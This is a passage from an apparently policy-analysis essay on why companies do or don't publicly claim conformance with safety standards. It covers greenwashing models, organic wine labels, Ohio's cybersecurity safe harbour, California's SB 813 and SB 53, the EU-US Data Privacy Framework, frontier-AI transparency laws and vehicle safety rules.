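| Weak | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.22 | Reports both results |

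Both companies greenwash unless they face a penalty for it. With a penalty, the weak company admits its failure in order to get credit for its success. Staying silent would do it serious harm, because investors expect the worst from it. The strong company can safely say nothing, because investors will assume that its manager hasn't heard the results yet and that they are probably good. Lyon and Maxwell write that the threat of a backlash can cause some companies to "clam up". The public therefore learns more about the weak company than it would without the penalty, and less about the strong one.

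The strong company benefits from silence only because investors think its manager may not know the results. Suppose the penalty is so large that no company would report a success while hiding a failure, and let *k* be the chance that the manager knows each result. Lyon and Maxwell's equations then imply that a company with one success and one failure reports both if investors expect its projects to succeed at a rate below 1/(2 − *k*), and reports neither if they expect a higher rate. When *k* is 50%, the cut-off is about 67%, so the strong company stays silent. When *k* is 90%, the cut-off is about 91%, and the same company reports both because investors judge silence more harshly when the manager almost certainly knows the results.

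This suggests that a company with good internal safety records will find it harder to stay silent, provided that outsiders know the records exist. If van makers know that Norvane tracks every requirement of ISO 26262, it can't easily let them think it has never checked. Lyon and Maxwell also find that good environmental management systems discourage greenwash by companies with poor expected performance, and they think this may justify policies that encourage companies to adopt such systems.

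Some evidence from real companies suggests that scrutiny affects what they disclose. Work in Progress' *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (2016) describes research on companies that published many trivial environmental figures and left out the important ones. Scrutiny from civil society and the spread of global norms of transparency were key factors in how selective companies were. But the research measured how misleading the disclosures were, so it is weaker evidence on whether the same scrutiny led other companies to stop publishing.

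The activist in the model investigates every partial boast. Real critics can choose their targets, but the Midas Project investigates AI developers' promises in a similar way. It could accuse xAI of breaking its 50% limit on lying because xAI had published a number. A developer that had promised only to "take honesty seriously" would have given critics nothing to measure. Critics who want more checkable claims probably also need to criticise the developers that make none, which is harder to turn into a news story.

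### When a label lowers the price

A true claim can also reduce a company's sales. Delmas and Grant studied 13,426 Californian wines from 1,495 wineries, with vintages from 1998 to 2005. Some of the wineries used grapes that an outside body had certified as organic or biodynamic (similar to organic, but stricter), and these wineries could choose whether to mention the certification on the bottle. Researchers can therefore separate the effect of earning a certificate from the effect of advertising it, which is rare in studies of standards.

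*Eco-Labeling Strategies* (Delmas and Grant, 2008) found that certification raised the price of a wine by 13% and that adding the label lowered it by 20%. Labelled wines sold for about 7% less than similar conventional ones, according to *For California vintners, it's not easy being green*, a University of California, Los Angeles, article by Sullivan about the study. Both effects appeared only in wines that cost more than $25. Certified wines also scored about one point higher than conventional ones on *Wine Spectator*'s 100-point scale, with or without the label.

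Certification was expensive. Delmas and Grant cite estimates that switching to organic production adds 10–15% to costs for the first three or four years, and that organic and biodynamic vineyards yield 20–30% fewer grapes per acre. Even so, only a third of the winemakers with certified grapes said so on the label. Delmas told Sullivan that the rest must have suspected that customers wouldn't appreciate it. These winemakers could still benefit from the better grapes and, Delmas and Grant suggest, from a better reputation within the wine trade.

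The penalty most likely arose because drinkers confused two similar labels. "Organic wine" has no added sulphites, which are preservatives, so it can turn to vinegar sooner. "Made with organic grapes" refers only to the farming, and the winemaker may add sulphites. Organic wine gained a poor reputation in the 1970s and 1980s, which seems to have carried over to wines made with organic grapes.

These price effects are somewhat uncertain because few of the wineries were certified, and the wineries chose whether to use the label. A winery with a famous name may see no need for the label, while one that struggles to sell its wine may use it to attract buyers. If so, the label would look more harmful to prices than it was.

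An experiment avoids that problem because the researchers decide which bottles carry a label. Delmas and Lessem (2017), in *Eco-Premium or Eco-Penalty?*, showed 830 people across the United States pictures of four wine bottles at a time and asked which they would buy, if any. They randomly varied the label, price and region. People preferred the labelled wines when the price was low and the region had a weaker reputation, but preferred the conventional wine when it was expensive and came from a prestigious region. This suggests that they liked the idea of organic farming but took the label as a sign of lower quality. They didn't understand the difference between the two labels, and if anything they preferred "organic wine", the one with the real quality problem. The choices were hypothetical, so they are better evidence of how people interpret the labels than of what they would pay.

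A company that publishes a careful safety claim runs a similar risk. If Norvane lists two deviations from ISO 26262 and its competitor publishes nothing, a buyer who doesn't know that the standard allows reviewed deviations may conclude that Norvane's brake is worse. Norvane would then lose a sale for being more honest. The obvious response is to publish nothing and show the list only to people who can interpret it.

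But organic farming mostly benefits the environment, while a safe brake benefits the person who buys the van. Buyers also have no old prejudice against ISO 26262 like the one against organic wine. A safety claim is therefore less likely to lower the price, and most companies face a more realistic risk that customers won't notice it.

ISO 14001, a management-system standard for a company's effects on the environment, is more like a safety standard than an index or a wine label is. King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, point out that a company can adopt some or all of the standard's practices privately, while certification is public. They argue that companies get certified when buyers can't see the companies' practices or fear being cheated. They therefore expect certification to be more common among companies whose customers are far away, in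 foreign countries, or tied to them by long-term contracts.

King and colleagues illustrate the buyer's problem with the case of Ford, which couldn't observe whether its tyre supplier, Bridgestone-Firestone, was keeping up the process controls that stopped its tyres from failing. Those controls broke down during a strike at one plant, and the faulty tyres caused severe losses for both companies. A certificate might have reassured Ford before the strike, but it would not have prevented the breakdown, since a company can change its practices after the auditor has left.

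## Do legal protection and market access draw out claims?

Incentives seem to draw out public claims of conformance mainly when companies must make the claim to get the reward. More than 3,500 US companies have publicly declared that they follow a set of privacy principles, because the declaration makes it easier for them to receive personal data from Europe. Ohio gives companies that follow a recognised cybersecurity standard a defence in lawsuits, but they can use it without having told anyone beforehand that they follow one, and there is no count of how many adopted a standard because of it. In California, a bill would have protected certified AI developers from lawsuits, but legislators removed that protection before the bill became law in 2026.

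### Ohio's defence for companies that follow a standard

Ohio's law originated in a 2012 data breach at the insurer Nationwide. According to Curtiss (2026) in *Carrot Beats Stick*, a comparison of state laws, regulators investigated for five years, and negotiators kept returning to what counts as reasonable security during the settlement talks. Ohio's attorney general asked a group of private experts for advice. They proposed giving companies an economic reason to improve their security instead of trying to scare them, and Ohio passed the resulting law in 2018.

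The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* lists the standards a company may use, including the ISO/IEC 27000 family on information security and several NIST publications. LOGZONE gave itself a perfect score against one of those NIST publications. A company must create, maintain and comply with a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a listed standard. When the publisher revises the standard, the company has a year to conform to the new version.

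Suppose a thief steals the names and licence numbers of 40,000 van drivers from Norvane, and the drivers sue in Ohio for negligence. The law gives Norvane an affirmative defence, but Norvane must prove that it had a written programme, followed it, and kept it in reasonable conformance with the current version of a listed standard. It must also prove that the programme's scale suited the company's size, activities, data and resources, and the cost of security tools.

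If Norvane proves all this, it defeats the negligence claim. But the defence covers only torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence, so Norvane would still have to answer a claim for breach of contract, and the attorney general could take action against it.

Proving conformance may be hard. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth's *New Ohio Law Creates Safe Harbor for Certain Breach-Related Claims* points out that many of the listed frameworks are general rather than specific and tend to lack a formal certification process. A company can get a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the main standard in the ISO/IEC family, but Ohio's law doesn't say that a certificate is conclusive proof of conformance.

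Norvane doesn't have to register, file or publish anything before the breach. Announcing on its website that it followed a NIST standard would not have strengthened its defence, and would have given the drivers' lawyers one more statement to attack. So although Ohio's law gives companies a reason to conform, it doesn't give them a reason to announce it.

### Has anyone used it?

Curtiss wrote in January 2026 that no court had tested Ohio's law, but the evidence for this is from June 2022. In an article published that month, Government Technology's *Carrot or Stick*, state senator Bob Hackett, who co-sponsored the law, said he was unaware of any court test. A case could have gone unnoticed since then.

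Hackett suggested that the law might work by discouraging people from suing. That is possible, but deterred lawsuits leave no record, and the lack of cases could equally mean that companies ignore the law. Tony Sager, of the Center for Internet Security, said it was unclear how many companies were improving their security in response to such laws. Sager had reason to be optimistic, since he favours the approach and his organisation publishes one of the standards on Ohio's list. Ohio can't count the companies that rely on the law either, because it doesn't collect declarations.

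Other states have since passed their own versions, and Curtiss's comparison shows how much the bargain varies.

| State and year | What the company must show | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | A written programme that it follows and that reasonably conforms to a listed standard | A defence to tort claims over a breach |
| Utah, 2021 | Reasonable compliance with such a programme, and no failure to act on a known threat that led to the breach | A defence that also covers how it responded to the breach and notified people |
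| Connecticut, 2021 | Conformance to a listed standard, with six months to catch up with amendments | No punitive damages, unless it was grossly negligent or acted wilfully |
| Iowa, 2023 | A conforming programme that costs at least as much as the probable loss from a breach | A defence to tort claims |
| Tennessee, 2024 | No security programme at all | Protection from class actions, unless it was grossly negligent or acted wilfully |

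Connecticut's legislators had considered a full defence, but trial lawyers objected that it would unfairly favour companies. Curtiss doubts that relief from punitive damages alone will persuade many companies to meet the state's strict conditions. That may be right for data breaches, but the same relief could be worth much more to a maker of self-driving vehicles.

Iowa tried to replace the vague test of scale with a formula. A company multiplies the possible damage from a breach by the probability of a breach and must spend at least that amount. If a breach could cost $20 million and has a 5% chance of happening, the company must spend at least $1 million. But if that spending cuts the chance to 1%, the required amount falls to $200,000. Curtiss therefore calls the formula circular, and adds that companies often lack the data to estimate the probability.

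Tennessee's class-action law protects companies whether or not they follow a standard, so they have less reason to conform and even less to claim publicly that they do.

### How California's shield disappeared

SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025, originally offered a much larger reward. The attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications, and each body would have its own plan for checking that developers took "heightened care" to prevent injury and property damage. If a certified model hurt someone, the certificate would be a defence to any claim except one of intentional misconduct, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025).

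A developer would therefore have needed an outside body to certify its conformance before anyone got hurt. In court, it could then have shown the certificate, whereas a company in Ohio would have to argue over engineering records.

Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become one of the certifying bodies, sponsored the bill. A group of academics and civil society experts also supported it, arguing that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies to regulate. Senator Jerry McNerney's office stressed that the standards would be public and voluntary.

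Consumer lawyers and children's advocates opposed the bill, but so did TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which represent businesses that stood to gain the protection. TechNet wanted California to build on established bodies such as ISO. The Chamber complained that terms like "heightened care" lacked objective criteria. Both also objected that the bill gave industry too small a role in the certifying bodies. Even a very large legal benefit evidently did not persuade these groups to support the bill, at least while other people would write the standards.

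The Judiciary Committee's analysis argued that the shield would make companies less careful. It described a company that buys certified software for its self-driving vehicles, notices serious safety problems and deploys the vehicles anyway. If one of the vehicles killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't sue the company or the developer. The company would even have a reason not to look for problems, because problems it didn't know about couldn't make its conduct intentional.

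The Consumer Attorneys of California said that courts could already consider whether a company had met a good standard. They saw no reason for a poor standard to block an injured person's claim.

The committee also warned that certifiers competing for business would lower their standards to attract clients. I think this was the best objection to the original bill, because every certificate would have brought the same legal protection. Suppose a strict certifier charges $2 million and passes 60% of models, while a lax one charges $1 million and passes 95%. A customer who reads certificates might pay more for a model that passed the strict test, but a developer that wanted only the legal protection would choose the lax certifier.

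As safeguards, the bill let the attorney general revoke a certifier's designation if a model it had certified caused significant harm, and it made every designation expire after three years. But the attorney general couldn't modify a certifier's plan, and the certifier would audit its own independence from the industry. Fathom expected only a handful of organisations to qualify. With so few certifiers, they might compete less to be lenient, but the state would also find it harder to dismiss one.

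McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a plaintiff could rebut with evidence. The Judiciary Committee then approved the bill 10 to 0, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). The bill stalled in the Appropriations Committee in May, and McNerney amended it in January 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *California SB 813 AI Safety Commission 2026* (2026). LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that the Assembly passed the final version 67 to 6 on 30 August and the governor signed it on 9 September.

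The enacted version of SB 813 no longer contains a legal shield. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". No developer has to hire one. If an AI system harms someone, the fact that an audit took place under a standard the agency identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

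This adds little to the law in most states, where both sides can already use voluntary standards as evidence. It also gives developers no reason to make a public claim, since they can keep an audit private until someone sues. Verification organisations must report to the state every year on their methods, their funding and any changes to their application, but the law doesn't require them to report what they found about each developer.

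The enacted version does more to discourage lenient auditing. An auditing organisation may not accept payment that depends on the result of its assessment, and the agency must have procedures for suspending or removing organisations with a conflict of interest. Developers will still choose and pay their own auditors, but they have less reason to look for the most lenient one because a favourable assessment does not automatically give them legal protection.

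### A public promise that opens a market

European law restricts transfers of personal data to the United States, and the EU-US Data Privacy Framework gives American companies one lawful way to receive such data. To join, a company must certify to the US Commerce Department that it follows the framework's principles, publicly declare its commitment to them, publish a matching privacy policy and fully implement the principles. Joining is voluntary, but "effective compliance is compulsory" once a company has joined, according to the Commerce Department's February 2026 notice.

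The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring a deception case against a company that breaks its promise. Participants must renew their certification every year. The Commerce Department publishes a list of participants and a list of companies it has removed, with the reason for each removal, so anyone can check within a minute whether a company belongs to the framework. Checking whether the company follows the principles is much harder, because most of the evidence is in its own files.

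More than 3,500 companies had joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework (DPF) by 6 March 2026, according to remarks by Alex Greenstein, the framework's director at the Commerce Department, reported in LaCasse (2026), *IAPP Global Summit 2026*. The figure was just over 2,800 in the European Commission's October 2024 review, according to IAPP's *European Commission report reviews progress of EU-US DPF*, so participation grew by about a quarter in 17 months. Small and medium-sized companies make up 62% of participants, and 47% have fewer than 100 employees.

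A company outside the framework can still receive European data, usually by agreeing to standard contract terms with the sender. Greenstein said that joining the framework is easier, especially for small companies, and that some larger ones use the contracts and also join as a second layer of protection. The annual fee runs from $260 to $5,530, depending on revenue. The Commerce Department estimates that each submission takes 40 minutes, not including the work of bringing a company's practices into line with the principles.

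It is less clear how often companies get into trouble. The Commerce Department turned away 33 organisations in the framework's first year, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission Reports on the First Year of the EU-US Data*. The department does spot checks, sends companies questionnaires when it learns of possible problems, and refers problems it can't resolve to enforcers such as the FTC. LaCasse doesn't say how many referrals or cases there were.

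The FTC's *Trueface.ai, In the Matter of* records a settlement with a company that allegedly made false claims of certification under Privacy Shield, the framework's predecessor. Thru, Inc. settled similar allegations. Both cases concerned claims of membership, which the FTC could check against a list. They provide little evidence of how often companies break the principles after joining.

### Does this rule out fear of the law?

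The framework is good evidence that legal exposure alone doesn't stop companies from making formal claims. Its many participants volunteered to make a public promise that a federal agency can enforce, and they renew it every year.

But the added risk may be small. A company that publishes a privacy policy can already face an FTC case if the policy is false, so joining the framework adds to a risk it has already accepted. A false claim about a brake, however, could lead to a jury trial over someone's death. The framework shows that companies will accept some legal exposure for a useful reward, but not how large a reward a carmaker would want before declaring that a vehicle conforms to ISO 26262.

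Companies also avoid most of the cost of being checked, because the framework lets them certify themselves. Far fewer small firms might have joined if each had needed a $100,000 audit. So the framework's popularity could be due to the reward, the low cost or the modest legal risk, and the number of participants doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

Companies seem willing to claim conformance even when the legal benefit may not last. Bracy notes in *Trans-Atlantic data flows, the CBPR and AI* that the EU's highest court struck down both predecessors of the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The current framework has already faced a legal challenge too, yet the number of participants has kept growing.

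### Insurers and large customers

An insurer can reward conformance with a lower premium. Suppose Norvane pays $400,000 a year for liability insurance and a certificate costs $100,000 every three years, or about $33,000 a year. A 10% discount would pay for the certificate, but a 5% discount wouldn't. An insurer might also refuse to cover a company without a certificate, which would be a much stronger incentive.

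A large customer can go further and refuse to buy, as carmakers can with their suppliers. Pressure from the public is less predictable. *Defining "Reasonable" Cybersecurity* (Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis, 2023) cites a study of 43 companies in which the largest data breaches were associated with a loss of reputation, but the average breach was associated with a stronger brand, perhaps because it made the company better known. In consumer-facing sectors, however, breaches were associated with a loss of trust. Companies in those sectors may therefore have a commercial reason to protect data, but a study of breaches doesn't show whether consumers would reward a security certificate.

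Independent evidence about AI developers is scarce. The Judiciary Committee suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough to motivate certification without legal immunity, but it offered no data. Several developers already hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates that no law required. Demand from business customers is a plausible reason, and Gatik cited it for its audit of self-driving trucks. But a company that has paid for an audit has an interest in presenting it as worthwhile.

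Even when insurers and customers demand proof, the public may never see it. Norvane can send its certificate to an insurer or a van maker without publishing it. It could still lose its insurance cover or the contract if it made a false statement, so these private claims may be more careful than those on company websites.

### Why a bigger reward may not be enough

| Incentive | Who grants the reward, and when | Size of the reward | Is a public claim needed? | Did public claims increase? |
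|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio's law | A court, after a breach | Defeat of a tort claim | No | Unknown |
| SB 813, as introduced | A court, after an injury | Defeat of almost any injury claim | No, but the developer needed a certificate before the injury | It never took effect |
| SB 813, as enacted | A court, after an injury | One more piece of evidence | No | Too early to tell |
| Data Privacy Framework | The Commerce Department, on joining | An easier way to receive European data | Yes | Yes |
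| Insurance | The insurer, when it sets the terms | A lower premium, or any cover at all | No | Unknown |
| Customer demand | The customer, before it buys | A sale | Usually no | Unknown |

The original SB 813 and Ohio's law offer the largest rewards in the table, since a single lawsuit can cost millions. But a company gets the reward only if someone sues it and the court accepts its defence. A participant in the Data Privacy Framework gets a smaller reward as soon as it joins.

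The condition attached to a reward can matter more than its size, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Norvane has a 1% chance each year of facing a $10 million breach lawsuit, and Ohio's defence reduces Norvane's chance of losing by 30 percentage points. The defence is then worth $30,000 a year. Suppose also that the Data Privacy Framework saves Norvane $30,000 a year in lawyers' fees for contracts, and that any public claim adds $5,000 a year to its legal risk.

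Under Ohio's law, Norvane gains $30,000 by conforming without publishing a claim and $25,000 by conforming and publishing one, so it stays quiet. Under the framework, it makes the claim because doing so gains it $25,000, while staying quiet gains it nothing. Raising the value of Ohio's defence to $300,000 wouldn't change Norvane's choice, because publishing a claim would still leave it $5,000 worse off than staying quiet.

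The FDA lets a medical device maker submit less paperwork only if it signs a declaration. This condition is more like the framework's, though the declaration goes to a regulator and not to the public. Neither Ohio's defence nor Marchant's plan for self-driving vehicles requires a public declaration. Ohio could limit its defence to companies that had filed one before the breach, but a small company that followed a standard carefully and had never heard of the filing rule would then lose its defence.

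## What happens when governments require the claim?

Governments that require safety claims usually get them, but the claims tend to be definite only when someone other than the company sets the standard. US carmakers state plainly that their vehicles meet federal standards, which the carmakers didn't write. California requires frontier AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them choose most of the commitments in it. Around the time that law took effect, Anthropic and OpenAI began writing separate documents for regulators, with firm promises about procedure and weaker ones about stopping development. This fits the prediction that companies promise less when claims are required, although competition could also explain much of it.

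### What California requires

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in effect since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires such a developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects. These include its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and how it incorporates national and international standards. The word "approaches" is broad enough that a developer could probably cover the last subject by writing that its framework is "informed by" ISO/IEC 42001.

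The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new model, summarising its risk assessments, their results, how far outsiders took part, and "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements" of the framework. This reporting rule is the closest the law comes to requiring a claim of conformance. The developer has to describe what it did, but it doesn't have to address each commitment, list deviations, or sign a statement that it met them all. If the same rule applied to Norvane's brake controller, the company would have to describe the tests it ran but not say whether ISO 26262 required any others.

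A developer may change its framework at any time. If the change is material, the developer has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. So it could apparently relax a rule, release a model under the relaxed version and disclose the change three weeks later. It would have to publish its report on the model at release, though, which might reveal the change.

A large developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about its compliance with its framework. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This is more lenient than the rule for medical devices, under which a company can break the law by unintentionally falsifying a declaration of conformity. A developer that checks its records carefully and then announces that it followed its framework faces little risk under this part of the law, even if it turns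 out to be wrong.

The good-faith exception applies only to statements. A developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law even if it didn't mean to. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's argument that its wording was ambiguous might therefore excuse its statements about compliance, but it wouldn't excuse a breach if a court adopted the critics' reading.

One minor provision does use a formal declaration. A state office may designate a federal rule on reporting safety incidents as equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead, after which any failure to do so violates state law. As with the FDA's system, the company has to make the declaration to get the benefit.

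### Who would find a breach, and what it would cost

The law doesn't require anyone to audit a developer's compliance. It only requires developers to describe how they use third parties. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own protocols, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

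The state has to rely mostly on employees to report violations. A developer may not punish staff who work on serious safety risks for telling the Attorney General that they reasonably believe it has broken the law. It must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. These employees are the most likely to know about a skipped test, so protecting them may be more useful than an audit of policies alone, though it still depends on someone being willing to report a colleague.

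Only the Attorney General can sue under this law, so a watchdog such as the Midas Project can complain in public but can't take a developer to court. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. The maximum was $10 million until late amendments reduced it and added the good-faith exception, according to another California Assembly analysis.

Suppose Merrow, the invented AI developer, has promised to let outside experts finish testing each model before release. The tests would take six more weeks, and the new model would bring in $10 million a week. Even if Merrow permanently lost only a tenth of the delayed revenue, waiting would cost it $6 million. The largest fine for a single violation is $1 million, so Merrow would lose less by breaking the promise if that fine were the only consequence. But the statute doesn't define how to count violations, so a court might find several.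 Merrow would also have to consider its reputation and the chance that the breach would come up again in a lawsuit over an injury.

### New York's version

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

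New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to implement, publish and adhere to a framework, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so a developer can't avoid it by having its offices elsewhere. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

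Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the remaining differences, which concern incident response, ownership disclosures, penalties and oversight. Oversight is the most relevant to conformance. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the rulemaking and enforcement powers of New York's Department of Financial Services as broad. If those powers extend to the content of frameworks, the department could require developers to state for each commitment whether they had met it. It has not yet had an opportunity to do so.

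### What signing the European code commits a company to

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. They can show that they are meeting these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. A developer that doesn't sign the code has the same duties, but must show compliance by other means and can expect more questions from the European Commission.

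The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the safety chapter commits to write and follow a framework and to give the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model. METR quotes the code as requiring a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the code defines as one that "goes beyond best practice". ISO's drafting rules would probably forbid that requirement because whether a framework meets it is a matter of opinion.

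The code is more specific elsewhere. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the code. The developer always assesses four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it defines at least one tier beyond what its models can do now, so that it decides on safeguards before it needs them. It repeats the full assessment of its most capable model at least every six months, with some exceptions.

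METR notes that the code doesn't prescribe the tiers themselves. In the template's August 2025 version, a model reaches one cyber tier if it can succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. An outsider with access to the model could test that. But a developer could choose a much higher or vaguer tier and argue that it was still following the code.

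Even METR's template avoids claiming conformance. Its imaginary developer writes that its framework "aims to meet or exceed" the requirements of the code and of California's law, and METR warns that the text may not fully comply with either. This caution is reasonable in a template, but a developer that copied the sentence would be claiming only alignment with rules it has to obey.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the one on copyright. xAI's choice suggests that a company that refuses to sign a code may be objecting to something other than its safety commitments.

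The Commission publishes the names of the signatories. Outsiders can't easily check whether a company does what it committed to, because the full framework and model reports go to the AI Office and the public may get only summaries.

Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine these developers on 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so it is too early to tell how strictly it will interpret the code. The possible fines are much larger than the American ones, as the table shows for a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue.

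| Rule | When it applies | Maximum fine for this developer | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | The state Attorney General |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | From January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The state Attorney General and the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | About $300 million (3% of worldwide revenue) | The European Commission |
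| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | None | Nobody |

### An auditor without a standard

The last row of the table is a voluntary agreement that companies made with the president. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: controls on what models can do, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the findings.

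The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms similarly.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced several after meeting with the companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

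The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the standards for the controls are due. An audit compares evidence with criteria, and for now nobody outside the companies knows what the criteria will be. The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own, although the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards. An auditor could still spend that month learning how the company works, and a good one might help expose weak drafts of the standards.

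The auditor's task isn't clear either. According to Mascellino, under the accord the auditor assesses whether the controls work. In the White House's December statement, the auditor's job is to "monitor model safety", which could mean testing the models themselves. A company could hire an accounting firm to assess its controls but would need AI specialists to test its models.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules on who may do them, but the gaps are real. For example, a firm that had helped design a company's controls could apparently also audit them.

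Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments Stan lists requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. Anthropic and OpenAI might argue that they had already met the December deadline, since METR and others began working inside them in the autumn and the accord accepts either an auditor or an "evaluator". By February the public could know that all six companies have auditors without knowing whether any of the companies meets a standard.

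### Vehicles

Governments have more experience requiring claims about vehicles, where the results depend heavily on the kind of standard they choose. New York City chose a voluntary standard about people, SAE J3018, which covers road tests with a human safety driver, including how the company trains and supervises that driver. The standard is part of the requirements for the permit a company needs to test a self-driving car on the city's streets.

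Waymo received the first permit in August 2025, for up to eight cars with a specialist behind the wheel, so at least one company was willing to accept a named standard to get a permit. Other companies may have stayed away because they disliked the standard, but Manhattan's traffic or a state law that requires a human driver may also have deterred them. An assurance in a permit application goes to a city official rather than the public, and J3018 does not cover whether the car would be safe without the specialist.

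The federal government considered something broader in late 2020, when the US Department of Transportation asked for comments on a safety framework for self-driving systems and discussed ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 as possible foundations. No binding standard had followed by 30 July 2026, when the department's vehicle safety agency, NHTSA, announced a new package of measures. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) describes the agency's planned performance standard for automated vehicles as the first at national level.

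NHTSA will develop that standard over three years in a $5 million partnership with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, the part of SAE that houses the AVSC. Waymo and Aurora already say they follow AVSC guidance. If the new standard resembles that guidance, companies will probably be willing to certify that they meet it. That would add clarity, but the claims might again be about management and procedures.

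The rest of the package mostly makes it easier to put vehicles on the road. NHTSA allowed Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, made exemptions from existing rules more flexible, and began to update its guidance for the first time since 2017. None of the five measures Fischer describes requires a company to state that it conforms to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or UL 4600.

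Three weeks earlier, NHTSA had written to developers about driverless cars that blocked ambulances and drove into emergency scenes. It called the problem a "functional insufficiency", a term from ISO 21448, but didn't ask anyone to meet that standard. The letter named no company and set no level of performance, so a developer couldn't have claimed to comply with it.

A bill by Representative Kevin Mullin responds to the same problem with duties that outsiders could check. Operators would have to submit emergency guides based on an ISO format, update them within five days of a material change and make them publicly searchable within ten days of submission. They would also have to run a hotline with a 30-second response standard. A fire chief could check whether a company had met these duties in an afternoon, faster than anyone could find out whether its software recognises a flare on the road.

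In January 2026, a United Nations working party agreed a draft regulation on automated driving. It requires manufacturers to have a safety management system and a safety case, and to show that their vehicles are at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. In countries that approve vehicles before sale, an authority examines this evidence, runs its own tests and decides whether to grant approval. Manufacturers must also report on safety once the vehicles are in use.

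This looks more like the FDA's system than California's. The manufacturer still writes its own safety case, as a developer writes its own framework, but an outside authority has to accept it before the first sale. The United States doesn't take part in this approval system, so a carmaker could hold a government approval for its driving software in Germany while making no comparable claim in Arizona.

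### Did developers' promises get thinner?

Some people expect companies to promise less if the law requires them to keep their promises. The simplest way to test this is to compare what AI developers wrote before and after California's law took effect.

| Text | Before January 2026 | After, or written for the law |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Conditions for halting development | No core commitment to pause (February 2026) |
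| Anthropic's document for regulators | None | Risk tiers without binding mitigations |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Promise to halt development at Critical | The 2025 promise still stood when the law took effect |
| OpenAI's document for regulators | None | No promise to halt; a yearly review, and changes published within 30 days |
| METR's template | August 2025: no section on internal-use risk reports, no changelog | November 2025: both added |

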